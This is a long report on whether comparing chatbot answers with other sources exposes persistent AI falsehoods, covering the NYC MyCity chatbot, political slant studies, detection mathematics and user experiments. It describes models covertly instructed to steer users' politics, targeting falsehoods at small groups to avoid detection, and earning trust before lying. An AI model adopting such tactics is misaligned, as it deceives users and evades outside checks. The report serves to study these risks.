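# Whether Cross-Checking Exposes Persistent Falsehoods Told by AI Systems

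## What it takes for an AI system's falsehood to be exposed

People now ask AI chatbots about laws, elections and public policy, and some of the answers are false. A false answer given in one conversation may never be noticed, but one that a chatbot repeats for months seems easier to catch, because newspapers, public records, experts and rival chatbots cover many of the same topics, and someone should eventually compare the answers.

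A city government's chatbot could tell every shopkeeper for a year that a shop may refuse cash when the law forbids it. New York City came close to this. It launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023, promising "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) compared the chatbot's answers with the law. The chatbot had answered that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, although the city council had passed such a requirement in 2020. It had also answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

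In this report, a *sustained falsehood* is a false claim, or a consistent slant built from false or misleading claims, that an AI system repeats over time and across conversations, whether by design or by error. *Cross-checking* means comparing an AI system's claim with what at least one other source says about the same matter. It is most useful when the other source is *independent*, meaning that its errors don't have the same origin as the AI system's. For example, the text of a city law is independent of a chatbot, but a newspaper article drafted with that chatbot is not, even if the newspaper is a good one. *Exposure* is the whole process in which people notice a falsehood, confirm it, make it public and act on it.

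### Where a falsehood can enter an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train the model on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web, and errors and leanings that are common in that text tend to reappear in the chatbot's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and compared the political stances in it with those the models expressed. Across eight policy issues, the two correlated strongly (r = 0.88), and in most of the models the correlation was present before any later tuning. Eight issues is a small sample, however, and a stance on a policy such as welfare spending is not a falsehood.

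Governments can exploit this. State media make up a large share of web content in some smaller languages, up to 17.8% for Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links state control of the media to the behaviour of commercial models, which gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

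After this first training, developers tune the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Raters who reward pleasing answers over accurate ones push the model towards giving pleasing answers. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, warned that training on feedback such as clicks could produce falsehoods that influence readers without the developers knowing.

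A developer can also alter a model's answers to everybody at once by changing its instructions, a text that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. The change need not be obvious. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that they often could not distinguish leading models' answers to political questions from those of a model instructed to look neutral while steering the user towards partisan beliefs.

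Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, so they can repeat those pages' errors. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's focus on Ukraine. An English search about a third country's affairs is therefore presumably more likely to return Russian state media than Ukrainian.

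An AI system can draw on accurate sources and still give a false answer. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* reproduces a MyCity answer that correctly described the city's rules on reporting tips, then concluded that the employer could "therefore" keep a portion of the tips. A user who checked only that the rules existed would have missed the error.

### Error, lie, omission and slant

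The answer about tips was an error that benefited nobody, including the city. Such errors are common when the evidence is unclear. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of language models as go-betweens in party politics, found that the models reliably flagged missing evidence but gave confident answers when the evidence was vague or contradictory. They also relied on old training data to describe parties that had since changed their positions.

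Lying is harder to define for a machine than for a human. A human lie is usually a falsehood that the speaker does not believe and intends as a deception, but nobody has a settled way to say what a language model believes. Evans and colleagues therefore leave belief out and define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. In a more exact version, they consider many nearby worlds in which the facts differ and ask whether the statement varies with the facts or with what benefits the speaker.

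Evans and colleagues also distinguish a truthful system, whose statements are all or almost all true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. Cross-checking tests only truthfulness. It can show that a claim is false but not that anyone intended the falsehood, and the answer about cash would have read the same if an official had planted it. To establish intent, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the hidden instructions, the training data, internal messages, or a run of falsehoods that all favour one party. Evans and colleagues point out that even a test of honesty could miss a falsehood that is useful to a developer, since the developer could train the system to believe it.

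Checking an answer claim by claim doesn't expose omissions, because every claim in it may be true. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error message or an empty reply, while far more produced answers with material missing or diluted. To find such omissions, a checker has to start from the other source and look for what the chatbot left out. An open refusal is visible to the user, and researchers can measure refusals by changing one word in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese-developed models refused political requests about China substantially more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional country.

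A single comparison may not be enough to expose slant. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, to criticise Christianity and then to criticise Islam. It produced a long catalogue of harms for Christianity, but for Islam it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with many distinctions. Each answer is defensible alone, so the slant appears only when someone compares the two, and the evidence becomes convincing only over dozens of such pairs. Seven leading models scored between 25.2% and 47.4% on their measure of even treatment in tone and framing, where 100% would be perfect balance. Those percentages are rough because another language model did the grading and somebody had to decide which topics count as counterparts, but the ranking of the models held up with a different grader.

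### The expectation, premise by premise

The expectation that a sustained falsehood will be exposed rests on six premises, and if any one of them is false, the falsehood may stay hidden.

1. The chatbot repeats the falsehood in a recognisable form. If the answer changes with every asking, there is little for two people to compare.
2. Independent sources exist. New York's laws are public. On a remote war, or in a country with censored media, there may be nothing to set against the chatbot. Formal models of repeated comparison depend on this condition too.
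3. Someone compares. After the first news story the MyCity page advised users to "always double-check" its answers, as The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) noted. A shopkeeper with the time to do that hardly needed the chatbot.
4. The comparer can tell which side is right. Two sources that disagree prove only that at least one of them is wrong. A statute settles the question about cash, but few political questions have a statute.
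5. The finding spreads. A user who catches the chatbot out and closes the window has protected one person.
6. People stop trusting the system, or its owner changes it.

Together, the third and fifth premises require less than they seem to. Most users never need to check anything, as long as one competent person does and the others hear about it. This is the strength of the expectation, and it is why a small newsroom could find what a city government had missed or tolerated.

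Exposure has four stages: noticing, confirmation, publication and action. In New York, a single investigation covered the first three, but action took almost two more years. Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the answers were "wrong in some areas" and kept the tool online. The city added warnings, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The chatbot went offline only in February 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who presented the closure as a budget saving. The earlier reporting did play a part. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes his spokesperson as saying that a member of his transition team had seen it.

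### Carl Shulman's forecast

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, was hopeful about future AI advisers much more capable than those of 2024. In a July 2024 interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), his best guess was that they would greatly improve public knowledge and that people would largely converge on empirical truth wherever it exists.

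Shulman first argues that few people would pay for a service that announced it would constantly lie to them. Even the Soviet party's newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth". Outlets with poor reputations seldom invent a source, because that is too easy to check. Shulman expects AI to make subtler deceptions just as easy to check. An article can mislead using only true statements. A watchdog could detect this by testing what readers come to believe on questions with known answers, and AI would let it do so for a billion claims.

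Shulman also argues that people could learn from agreement between systems. Suppose engineers on the left and on the right each train a model purely to predict the world accurately, then inspect its internals to find what it represents as true. Shulman expects their answers to match, as scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. A voter who understands none of the technology could then take the match as a sign that the answers are true. This works only if the systems do not make the same errors. Shulman also grants that a bystander who cannot verify which systems are honest may remain helpless.

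One of two fears Shulman raises in the same interview, transcribed by 80,000 Hours, is that AI products will flatter their users' worldviews. People already prefer media that confirm what they think, and a product can serve this taste without calling itself propaganda. The user takes a religious or political view as given and asks the AI to help protect it. The resulting system reasons normally about code and plumbing but differently about that view. Shulman suggests that an early step would be for the system to stop the user thinking about how it was set up, so the user would never start cross-checking it. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), which credits Shulman with many of its ideas, adds that communities might press their members to use such systems, and that people whose judgement has deteriorated far enough may no longer switch to anything better.

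The other fear is of states that impose a worldview. Shulman notes that managing what people believe is already official doctrine in North Korea and China. Iran's ruling clerics might see that some AI systems weaken faith and others strengthen it. If they required the second kind for everyone, including themselves, they too would lose touch with the facts. The few remedies he offers are to study these dynamics, publicise them, and withhold powerful models from such governments, though openly available models make withholding difficult.

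The point about demand is weaker than the rest of his case. It applies to propaganda that buyers recognise, but the slant that Phan and colleagues measured is unlabelled. Flattery may arise even when no buyer asks for it. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained the small model Mistral-7B on the preferences of users identified as Democrats or Republicans. Afterwards, the party label changed the model's answer on roughly 19–24% of test questions. The average political shift was slight, and the researchers trained each type of model only once, so the result suggests that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure its size in public chatbots. The work of Waight and colleagues broadens the concern about states, because a government that fills the web with its own media can influence models it neither owns nor regulates.

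### How a chatbot differs from a broadcaster

When a television station misreports a policy, every viewer hears the same words, including experts and the people concerned. A recording settles any dispute about the wording.

A chatbot is in one way easier to examine than a broadcaster, because anyone can reword a question, swap the names of the parties, repeat the test a thousand times and publish all the results. A viewer cannot make a station rerun its bulletin with left and right swapped, but Phan and colleagues did essentially that with chatbots to find the slant they reported.

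Each conversation with an AI system is private. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a future system could tell the truth to people who know a subject and lie to those who know least, so that nobody able to expose the falsehood would ever encounter it. Researchers have since measured milder differences in what users are told. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that Qwen-3-Max opened its answers on border security with facts about enforcement for one group of users, and that the grouping was associated with age and sex. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT had stored different political profiles through its memory and settings. When asked about the news of a given month, it picked different stories for different profiles, though its answers on climate science were similar.

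Two people who compare notes may find that a chatbot gave them different answers, neither necessarily false. Answers also vary by language, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese and English, and over time. Anyone who reports a false answer therefore needs to record the exact question, the language, the account settings and the date. Even then, the chatbot's owner may be able to reply truthfully that it no longer gives that answer.

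## What theory predicts about repeated comparison

When no statute settles a political question, a user who compares a chatbot with a newspaper usually has to judge from a pattern of agreements and disagreements. Honest sources sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and a slanted source often agrees with honest ones because many of its claims are true.

### How one user's evidence adds up

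Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the weight that each comparison deserves. It is easiest to use with odds. A 5% chance that a system is slanted is the same as odds of 1 to 19. After each comparison, the user multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result if the system is slanted divided by its probability if the system is honest (here "honest" means only "without a slant"):

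new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take an invented example. The user starts from a 5% chance that the system is slanted. An honest system disagrees with the checking source on 5% of claims, and a slanted one on 30%. A disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and an agreement multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the user checks ten claims and finds three disagreements, the odds become

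(1/19) × 6³ × 0.737⁷ ≈ 1.34

which is a probability of about 57%. Twenty checks with six disagreements amount to the same evidence twice over. The odds rise to about 34 to 1, a probability of 97%.

| Checks | Disagreements | Chance that the system is slanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 6 | 97% |
| 20, against a source that shares 60% of the slanted claims | 3 | 18% |

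A single disagreement deserves some attention because it raises the probability from 5% to 24%. But an honest system produces at least one disagreement in ten checks about 40% of the time. A user who finds exactly one disagreement in ten checks should end up less suspicious than at the start, but a user who remembers only the disagreement will become more suspicious.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the source is not independent. Of the slanted system's 30 disagreements in every 100 checks, 5 are ordinary mistakes and 25 come from the slant. If the source repeats 60% of the slanted claims, it agrees with the system on 15 of those 25, and the disagreement rate falls to 15%. Each disagreement then multiplies the odds that the system is slanted by only 3, and three disagreements in twenty checks put the chance of a slant at about 18%. This figure assumes that the user knows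 about the overlap. A user who believes the source is independent would expect a slanted system to disagree on 30% of claims, and would therefore put the chance at about 6%, barely above the starting figure.

The calculation also assumes that the source is more reliable than the chatbot. If both were equally likely to be slanted, six disagreements in twenty would show that something was wrong with one of them, and each would have a little under a 50% chance of being at fault. A third source could help identify which one, provided it was independent of both.

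Twenty comparisons do not always provide twenty pieces of evidence. The answers to twenty questions about one battle may all depend on the same disputed report, which makes comparing them closer to a single check.

### How many users it takes

The public as a whole needs only one successful checker. Let *q* be the chance that a given user finds the falsehood and makes it known, and let *N* be the number of users who receive it. Each user fails to do so with probability 1 − *q*. If they act independently, they all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of public detection is

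1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose each user who receives the falsehood has a 1 in 100,000 chance (*q*) of exposing it to the rest. If a million users receive it, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is above 99.99%. With 100,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 users it is about 1%.

A falsehood aimed at a small group is therefore much safer for whoever planted it. It is safer still if the group knows little about the subject, because *q* then falls along with *N*. Evans and colleagues warned about this case.

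Targeting protects each falsehood better than it protects the system's developer. Suppose a developer plants a thousand different falsehoods, each for a separate group of a thousand users. Each has a 1% chance of coming to light, but on average ten will, and the chance that at least one does is the same 99.99% as before. If people treat the first one they find as an isolated mistake, the other 990 or so stay hidden. If they search for similar cases, targeting has only delayed the developer's exposure.

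Users also differ in how likely they are to find a falsehood. Ten reporters who each have a 10% chance of finding it have a 65% chance of exposing it between them, while a million people who each have a 1 in 10 million chance have less than a 10% chance between them. An audience's size is therefore a poor guide to its safety if the specialists are in a different audience.

The formula's weakest assumption is that users act independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every source users can reach repeats the falsehood. If they all do, nobody can detect it, so the chance of public detection cannot exceed 50%, even with a billion users. Users may also check less because they expect others to do it. If doubling the number of users halves each one's chance of detection, the extra users do not raise the chance of public detection. Dependence can sometimes make detection more likely, though,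 because one published complaint can lead hundreds of people to try the same question.

False alarms are another problem. If a million people each made twenty checks of an honest system, about 330 of them would find six or more disagreements by chance, and each would be at least 97% sure of a slant. The public would hear from these people as well as from those who had found a real slant. Confirmation is therefore a separate stage of exposure, in which someone repeats the comparison on fresh claims.

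### Earning trust before abusing it

Both calculations assume that the system behaves consistently, but an owner who wants to mislead has a reason to vary its behaviour. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modelled a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy. No binding contract protects the listener, and the adviser can show reliability only through actions.

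An enemy who misleads the listener at the first opportunity gains once and loses all later influence. If the enemy instead gives accurate and valuable advice, the listener can't tell them from a friend and relies more heavily on their next piece of advice. The enemy therefore does better by telling the truth for a while before deceiving the listener. In the work that followed from this idea, according to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), early trust-building typically precedes exploitation, which then destroys the trust.

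The timing of the lie depends on the stakes. Suppose an enemy adviser values the listener's continuing trust at 20, a lie about a minor matter at 1 and a lie about an election at 100. The enemy will answer every minor question truthfully and lie about the election. A listener who has tested the adviser on a hundred minor questions has learned very little about whether the adviser will lie about the election, because a friend and an enemy would have given the same answers.

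An honest period can make a later slant harder to detect, as the invented example from Bayes' rule shows. A user checks a system twenty times before it has any slant and finds one disagreement, as expected. The user's estimate of the chance of a slant drops from 5% to about 0.1%. The system then begins to slant its answers, and the next twenty checks produce six disagreements. A new user who saw only those twenty checks would estimate the chance of a slant at 97%, but the first user, who adds them to the earlier record, reaches only 38%.

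That user mistakenly treats the old and new systems as one. A human adviser's character may be fairly stable, but a developer can retrain a chatbot or rewrite its hidden instructions overnight without changing its name. A new owner or government can also take over a system that was honest for years and inherit the trust it earned.

Sobel's theory is also partly reassuring because it explains why long relationships can work without contracts. An adviser who expects valuable future business has something to lose by lying. A company that hopes to sell its AI system for decades therefore has good reason not to risk its reputation on a small deception, which supports Carl Shulman's argument that buyers will not pay for a system known to lie. This restraint weakens when the company expects to fail or be sold, or when a single lie is worth more than all its later sales, and disappears if customers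 never find out they were misled.

### Slant that pleases the audience

A news outlet can slant its reports without hostile intent. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news firms that want a reputation for accuracy. Audiences do not know how reliable a firm is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. A firm can then look more reliable by telling people what they expect to hear.

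A simplified example shows why a reader who cares only about accuracy can have this effect. Suppose the reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. Half of all outlets are careful and always right, and the other half are careless and report "true" or "false" at random. If an outlet reports that the claim is true, the reader's estimate that it is careful rises from 50% to 62%, because a careful outlet was likely to report that. If it reports that the claim is false, the estimate falls to 29%. So an outlet that knows the claim is false damages its reputation by saying so.

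Later feedback changes the incentive. Suppose the facts eventually come out. An outlet that correctly reported the claim as false now has a 67% chance of being careful in the reader's eyes, while one that reported it as true has none. In this example the truthful report is better for the outlet's reputation as long as the reader has more than about a one-in-three chance of learning the facts. Below that, slant pays. (The example simplifies by having readers take reports at face value, without allowing for slant.)

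Gentzkow and Shapiro's model likewise predicts less severe bias when consumers receive independent evidence about what is true. It also predicts that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and they present a range of evidence consistent with both predictions. In their model, bias can arise even if nobody wants it, and it can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the outlets.

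The model gives a reason to expect AI systems' slant to vary by subject. Users learn within days whether a chatbot was right about an election result, but they may never learn whether it was right that a tax cut caused a recession, because nobody can observe the same economy without the cut. When users can't check an answer, a system trained on their ratings gets little reward for contradicting what users believe.

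The prediction about competition is less secure. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, people want the truth but misjudge who provides it. Other economists have modelled readers who prefer to have their beliefs confirmed, or reporters who have their own ideology. Besley and Prat point out in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) that in those models, more independent outlets can increase bias. Shulman's fear of AI products that flatter their users' worldviews fits the models in which readers want confirmation. If he is right about what people want, having more chatbots to choose from will mostly help them find one that flatters their views.

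### The price of silencing every outlet

Independent rivals can correct a falsehood only if nobody silences them. Besley and Prat ask when a government could afford to silence the media without formal censorship. In their model, voters must decide whether to re-elect a politician who may be good or bad. If the politician is bad, the media may obtain proof. The politician can then offer each outlet a bribe to suppress the story, or a subtler reward, such as a regulation that benefits another of the owner's businesses.

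The prediction depends largely on three assumptions: outlets can hide news but cannot fabricate it, they all have the same information, and every voter learns the truth if even one outlet publishes it.

Let *a* be the revenue that an outlet earns if it alone carries the story. If several outlets carry it, they divide the audience equally. The politician gains *r* from staying in office. It costs the politician τ times *a* to give an outlet a benefit worth *a*, where τ (tau) stands for the legal and practical obstacles to rewarding the media. With *n* outlets, the politician buys them all only if

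*n* × τ × *a* ≤ *r*

Each outlet's price is the full *a* because, if all the others sell their silence, an outlet that refuses is the only one with the story and collects the whole audience. The politician therefore has to pay every outlet as if it were the only one able to report. Suppose *a* = 10, τ = 2 and *r* = 100. Silence then costs 20 per outlet, and the politician can afford to buy up to five outlets. With six, the politician buys none of them, because one published report makes the other payments worthless. If each outlet asked only for its share of the divided audience, the total bill would stay at 20 however many outlets there were, so adding outlets would give no protection.

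Under President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept detailed accounts of his bribes. He paid the media about a hundred times more than he paid judges and politicians, according to research that Besley and Prat cite, which suggests that he saw the media as the strongest check on the government. Besley and Prat also compare 88 countries and find that where the state owned a large share of the newspapers, political chief executives had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere, and corruption was higher. Concentrated ownership was also associated with longer tenure and more corruption. They call this evidence crude and do not claim that it shows cause and effect.

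Their extensions of the model are less comforting. In one, some falsehoods are harder to uncover than others, and outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. The politician then needs to buy only the few good outlets that have uncovered the story, and the many weak ones cost nothing. Counting outlets therefore overstates the protection when few of them can uncover the falsehood. The same would hold for chatbots if thousands of websites discussed their answers but only three organisations could test them properly.

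In another extension, the politician rewards outlets with access, such as exclusive interviews, instead of money. An AI developer could similarly give friendly testers early or deeper access. Besley and Prat find that having many outlets still helps, because an "exclusive" shared among many outlets is worth little to each.

A third result is that a country without scandals may have either very independent media or very pliable media. When politicians can choose how much to steal, independent media deter theft, while pliable media fail to report it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that nobody has accused of slant may be honest or may lack capable critics.

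The central result carries over to AI only if silencing or corrupting each additional source adds to the cost. That assumption is reasonable for newspapers with different owners but poor for AI systems trained on the same web pages, because state media of the kind that Waight and colleagues studied can influence many models at the same cost as influencing one.

### When agreement is worth counting

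A user who sees a chatbot, a rival chatbot and a website agree may feel that three sources have confirmed the claim. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this kind of reasoning in people in *Experts* (2001). He considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the evidence. The novice can listen to their arguments, count the other experts on each side, or check the two experts' credentials, biases or track records.

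Goldman gives two examples against judging a claim by how many people agree with it. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more support for a doctrine than the guru does. A rumour is no better supported when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same place.

He then proves the point with Bayes' rule. Suppose source X asserts a claim. How much should it matter that source Y asserts it too? X's assertion has a likelihood ratio of its own, and Y's agreement multiplies it by a second ratio:

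chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

A blind follower agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y instead repeats 80% of X's true assertions and 80% of its false ones, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong.

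Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a chatbot then asserts it. If the chatbot is three times as likely to assert the claim when it is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3), the probability that the claim is true rises to 75%. Agreement from an independent source of equal quality raises it to 90%. Agreement from a source that agrees with the chatbot on 90% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones raises it from 75% to about 82%. If the second source agrees equally often with true and false claims, its agreement leaves the probability at 75%.

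According to Goldman, a second source Y can add to the evidence from a first source X in two ways. Y can reach the claim by a separate route, like a second eyewitness or a second experiment, or Y can look for flaws in X's reasons and find none. A newspaper that reads a chatbot's answer and then phones the ministry is doing the second, while one that just pastes the answer into an article is doing neither.

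The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Alvin Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between experts may assume there is none. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often take opinions from the same third parties, directly or indirectly, so not knowing of a connection is a bad reason to assume the experts are independent. His answer applies at least as strongly to AI systems, because their developers draw heavily on the same web.

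David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), also argues that the number of people who agree matters. She points out that someone who takes a view from another person can still watch for reasons to reject it, so the fact that they continue to hold it is evidence.

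Lackey's point is close to Goldman's second route, so the two disagree mainly about how common careful followers are. A different case is a stronger objection to a blanket rule. Goldman's proof assumes the novice already knows that Y depends on X. Suppose instead that a newspaper with high standards tried ten chatbots and chose to rely on one. A user who learns of that choice learns something about the chatbot, even if the newspaper now copies it without checking.

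The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that if one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief carries no more weight than one of their beliefs alone. The same holds for twenty thinkers. By this test, the newspaper's choice of chatbot carried information because it was not predictable, but the hundredth article it copied from that chatbot added none. Before comparing sources, a user can ask whether the second would have given the same answer even if the claim were false.

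Where no second source passes that test, track records may be the best evidence left. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A novice who sees many such predictions come true can recognise an expert without becoming one. This is more reliable than judging by fluency, which chatbots have in abundance and which Goldman warns may only reflect practice at debating.

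### Conditions under which comparison fails

The simplest reason cross-checking fails is that the user makes too few checks. At the rates in the invented example, five checks of a slanted system will most often produce one or two disagreements. One disagreement puts the chance of a slant at about 9%, and two put it at 43%, so a user who stops after five checks will usually keep trusting the system.

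Rare falsehoods take far more checks to detect. At a disagreement rate of 30%, a user needs on average about 18 checks to become 95% sure of the slant. At 15%, the rate when the source shares much of the slant, the user needs about 84. If the system slants only one small subject, so that its overall rate is 7% against an honest system's 5%, the user needs about 1,560, which is more than any ordinary user will do. Someone who already suspects the subject can avoid most of these checks by asking only about that subject, so a tip-off is very valuable. When a falsehood is told to few people, it is less likely that anyone will suspect the subject.

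A shared origin between an AI system and the source used to check it is a worse problem than too few checks, because more checking may not overcome it. If the source repeats every slanted claim, the two will disagree no more often than if the system were honest, so no number of comparisons will reveal the slant. As the comparisons accumulate, the user will become more confident in a mistaken conclusion.

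Several safeguards fail when listeners get no later feedback on whether a claim was true, as with claims about motives, secret operations and what would have happened under another policy. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant then improves a firm's reputation. In Sobel's model, an enemy can lie without losing the listener's trust, and in Goldman's account, a novice has no track record to examine.

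Finally, the system may change after it has earned trust. A user can guard against this by restarting the count whenever the developer releases a new version or gets a new owner, but a developer can rewrite hidden instructions without announcing it. Outside testers who ask the same questions every week are more likely to notice, as long as the system gives them the same answers it gives everyone else.

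## Experiments on people who use, doubt or check a chatbot

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a careful user should draw from a series of comparisons. To find out what people actually conclude, researchers have asked them to look up political facts with a chatbot, check doubtful claims with a search engine or an AI system, and talk with chatbots that had hidden instructions to change their minds. The results bear mostly on two premises of the expectation that cross-checking exposes persistent falsehoods: that someone compares, and that they can tell which side is right.

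### Looking up facts with a chatbot or a search engine

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the UK general election of July 2024. They estimated that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. Among those users, 87% thought the answers were accurate.

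To test whether this habit misinforms people, the same researchers ran randomised trials with 2,858 UK residents in total. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the four subjects, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two subjects each person did not research served as a further comparison.

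Researching the statements raised belief in the true ones and lowered belief in the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The margin of error for the difference between the tools was wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others.

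This is good evidence that an ordinary commercial chatbot could replace a search engine for this kind of question in 2024, but weak evidence about sustained falsehoods. The participants had no planted falsehood to find, because nobody had built these chatbots to mislead people about facts.

A follow-up with 1,711 people came a little closer. It compared GPT-4o on its normal settings with versions instructed to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither set of instructions changed people's beliefs more than the normal settings did. But neither set told the model to misstate facts. The persuasive version also picked its side at random, so shifts towards the truth and away from it could have cancelled out in the average. Luettgau and colleagues warn that their results may underestimate what a strongly biased model could do. Their sessions were short, and their models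 could not search the web.

### Searching for a false story

Checking a suspicious claim differs from researching a subject. Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies encourage people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five US experiments, using popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. Six professional fact-checkers rated the articles, and their most common verdict counted as the truth.

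In the first experiment, 3,006 people judged articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged only one of two groups to search online before judging. Searching raised the chance that a person would rate a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30%. It also raised belief in false articles in the other four experiments, which changed the design or the subject.

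| Experiment | Change in rating false articles as true | Change in rating true articles as true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Recent articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. The same articles three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about Covid-19, June 2020 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
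| 5. Recent articles, separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. The third experiment suggests that the effect isn't due to the news being recent, since fact-checkers had had months to respond to the articles.

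The right-hand column of the table makes the result look less bad, because searching made people more likely to believe true news as well as false. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, while in the other three it rose less. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that searching did little to help people tell true articles from false ones. A search that confirms true and false stories alike is close to what Alvin Goldman called a non-discriminating reflector, a source whose agreement adds no evidence.

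Aslett and colleagues attribute the harm to *data voids*, which are subjects, or wordings of a subject, for which a search returns few reliable pages and mostly unreliable ones. Several publishing habits create these voids. Low-quality sites copy stories from each other, which makes one invented story look like several reports. They also use distinctive phrases and encourage readers to search for those phrases. Reliable outlets often ignore the story, and fact-checkers never get to most false claims.

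The fifth experiment tested this explanation directly. Its 1,677 participants agreed to install a browser extension, which recorded the first ten Google results for most of the searches. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when the article was true. People who saw unreliable sites in at least one link in ten believed the false articles more often than people who had not searched. Searching made no difference for people who saw only very reliable sites.

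That last result deserves more attention than the headline finding, because it means that good search results neither raised nor lowered belief in the false articles. However, the researchers did not assign search results at random, so people who got good results may have differed in other ways from those who got bad ones.

Searches that copied the article's wording were much more likely to return unreliable sites. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline.

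If a chatbot picked up a false claim from a cluster of unreliable pages, it may have picked up their phrasing too, and pasting its sentence into a search engine will lead the user back to them. Searching for the event in neutral words is safer. Participants in these experiments were told to search, which is much less training than a course in *lateral reading*, the fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page to look up what others say about its source.

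A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and rated both the speakers and the content as less credible after searching the internet than before. The subject alone can't explain the difference, because the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues also concerned Covid-19. But the viewers had rated the videos' credibility low even before searching. People who already doubt a claim may search for reasons to reject it, while people with no opinion may take the first page of results as confirmation.

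### Asking an AI system to do the checking

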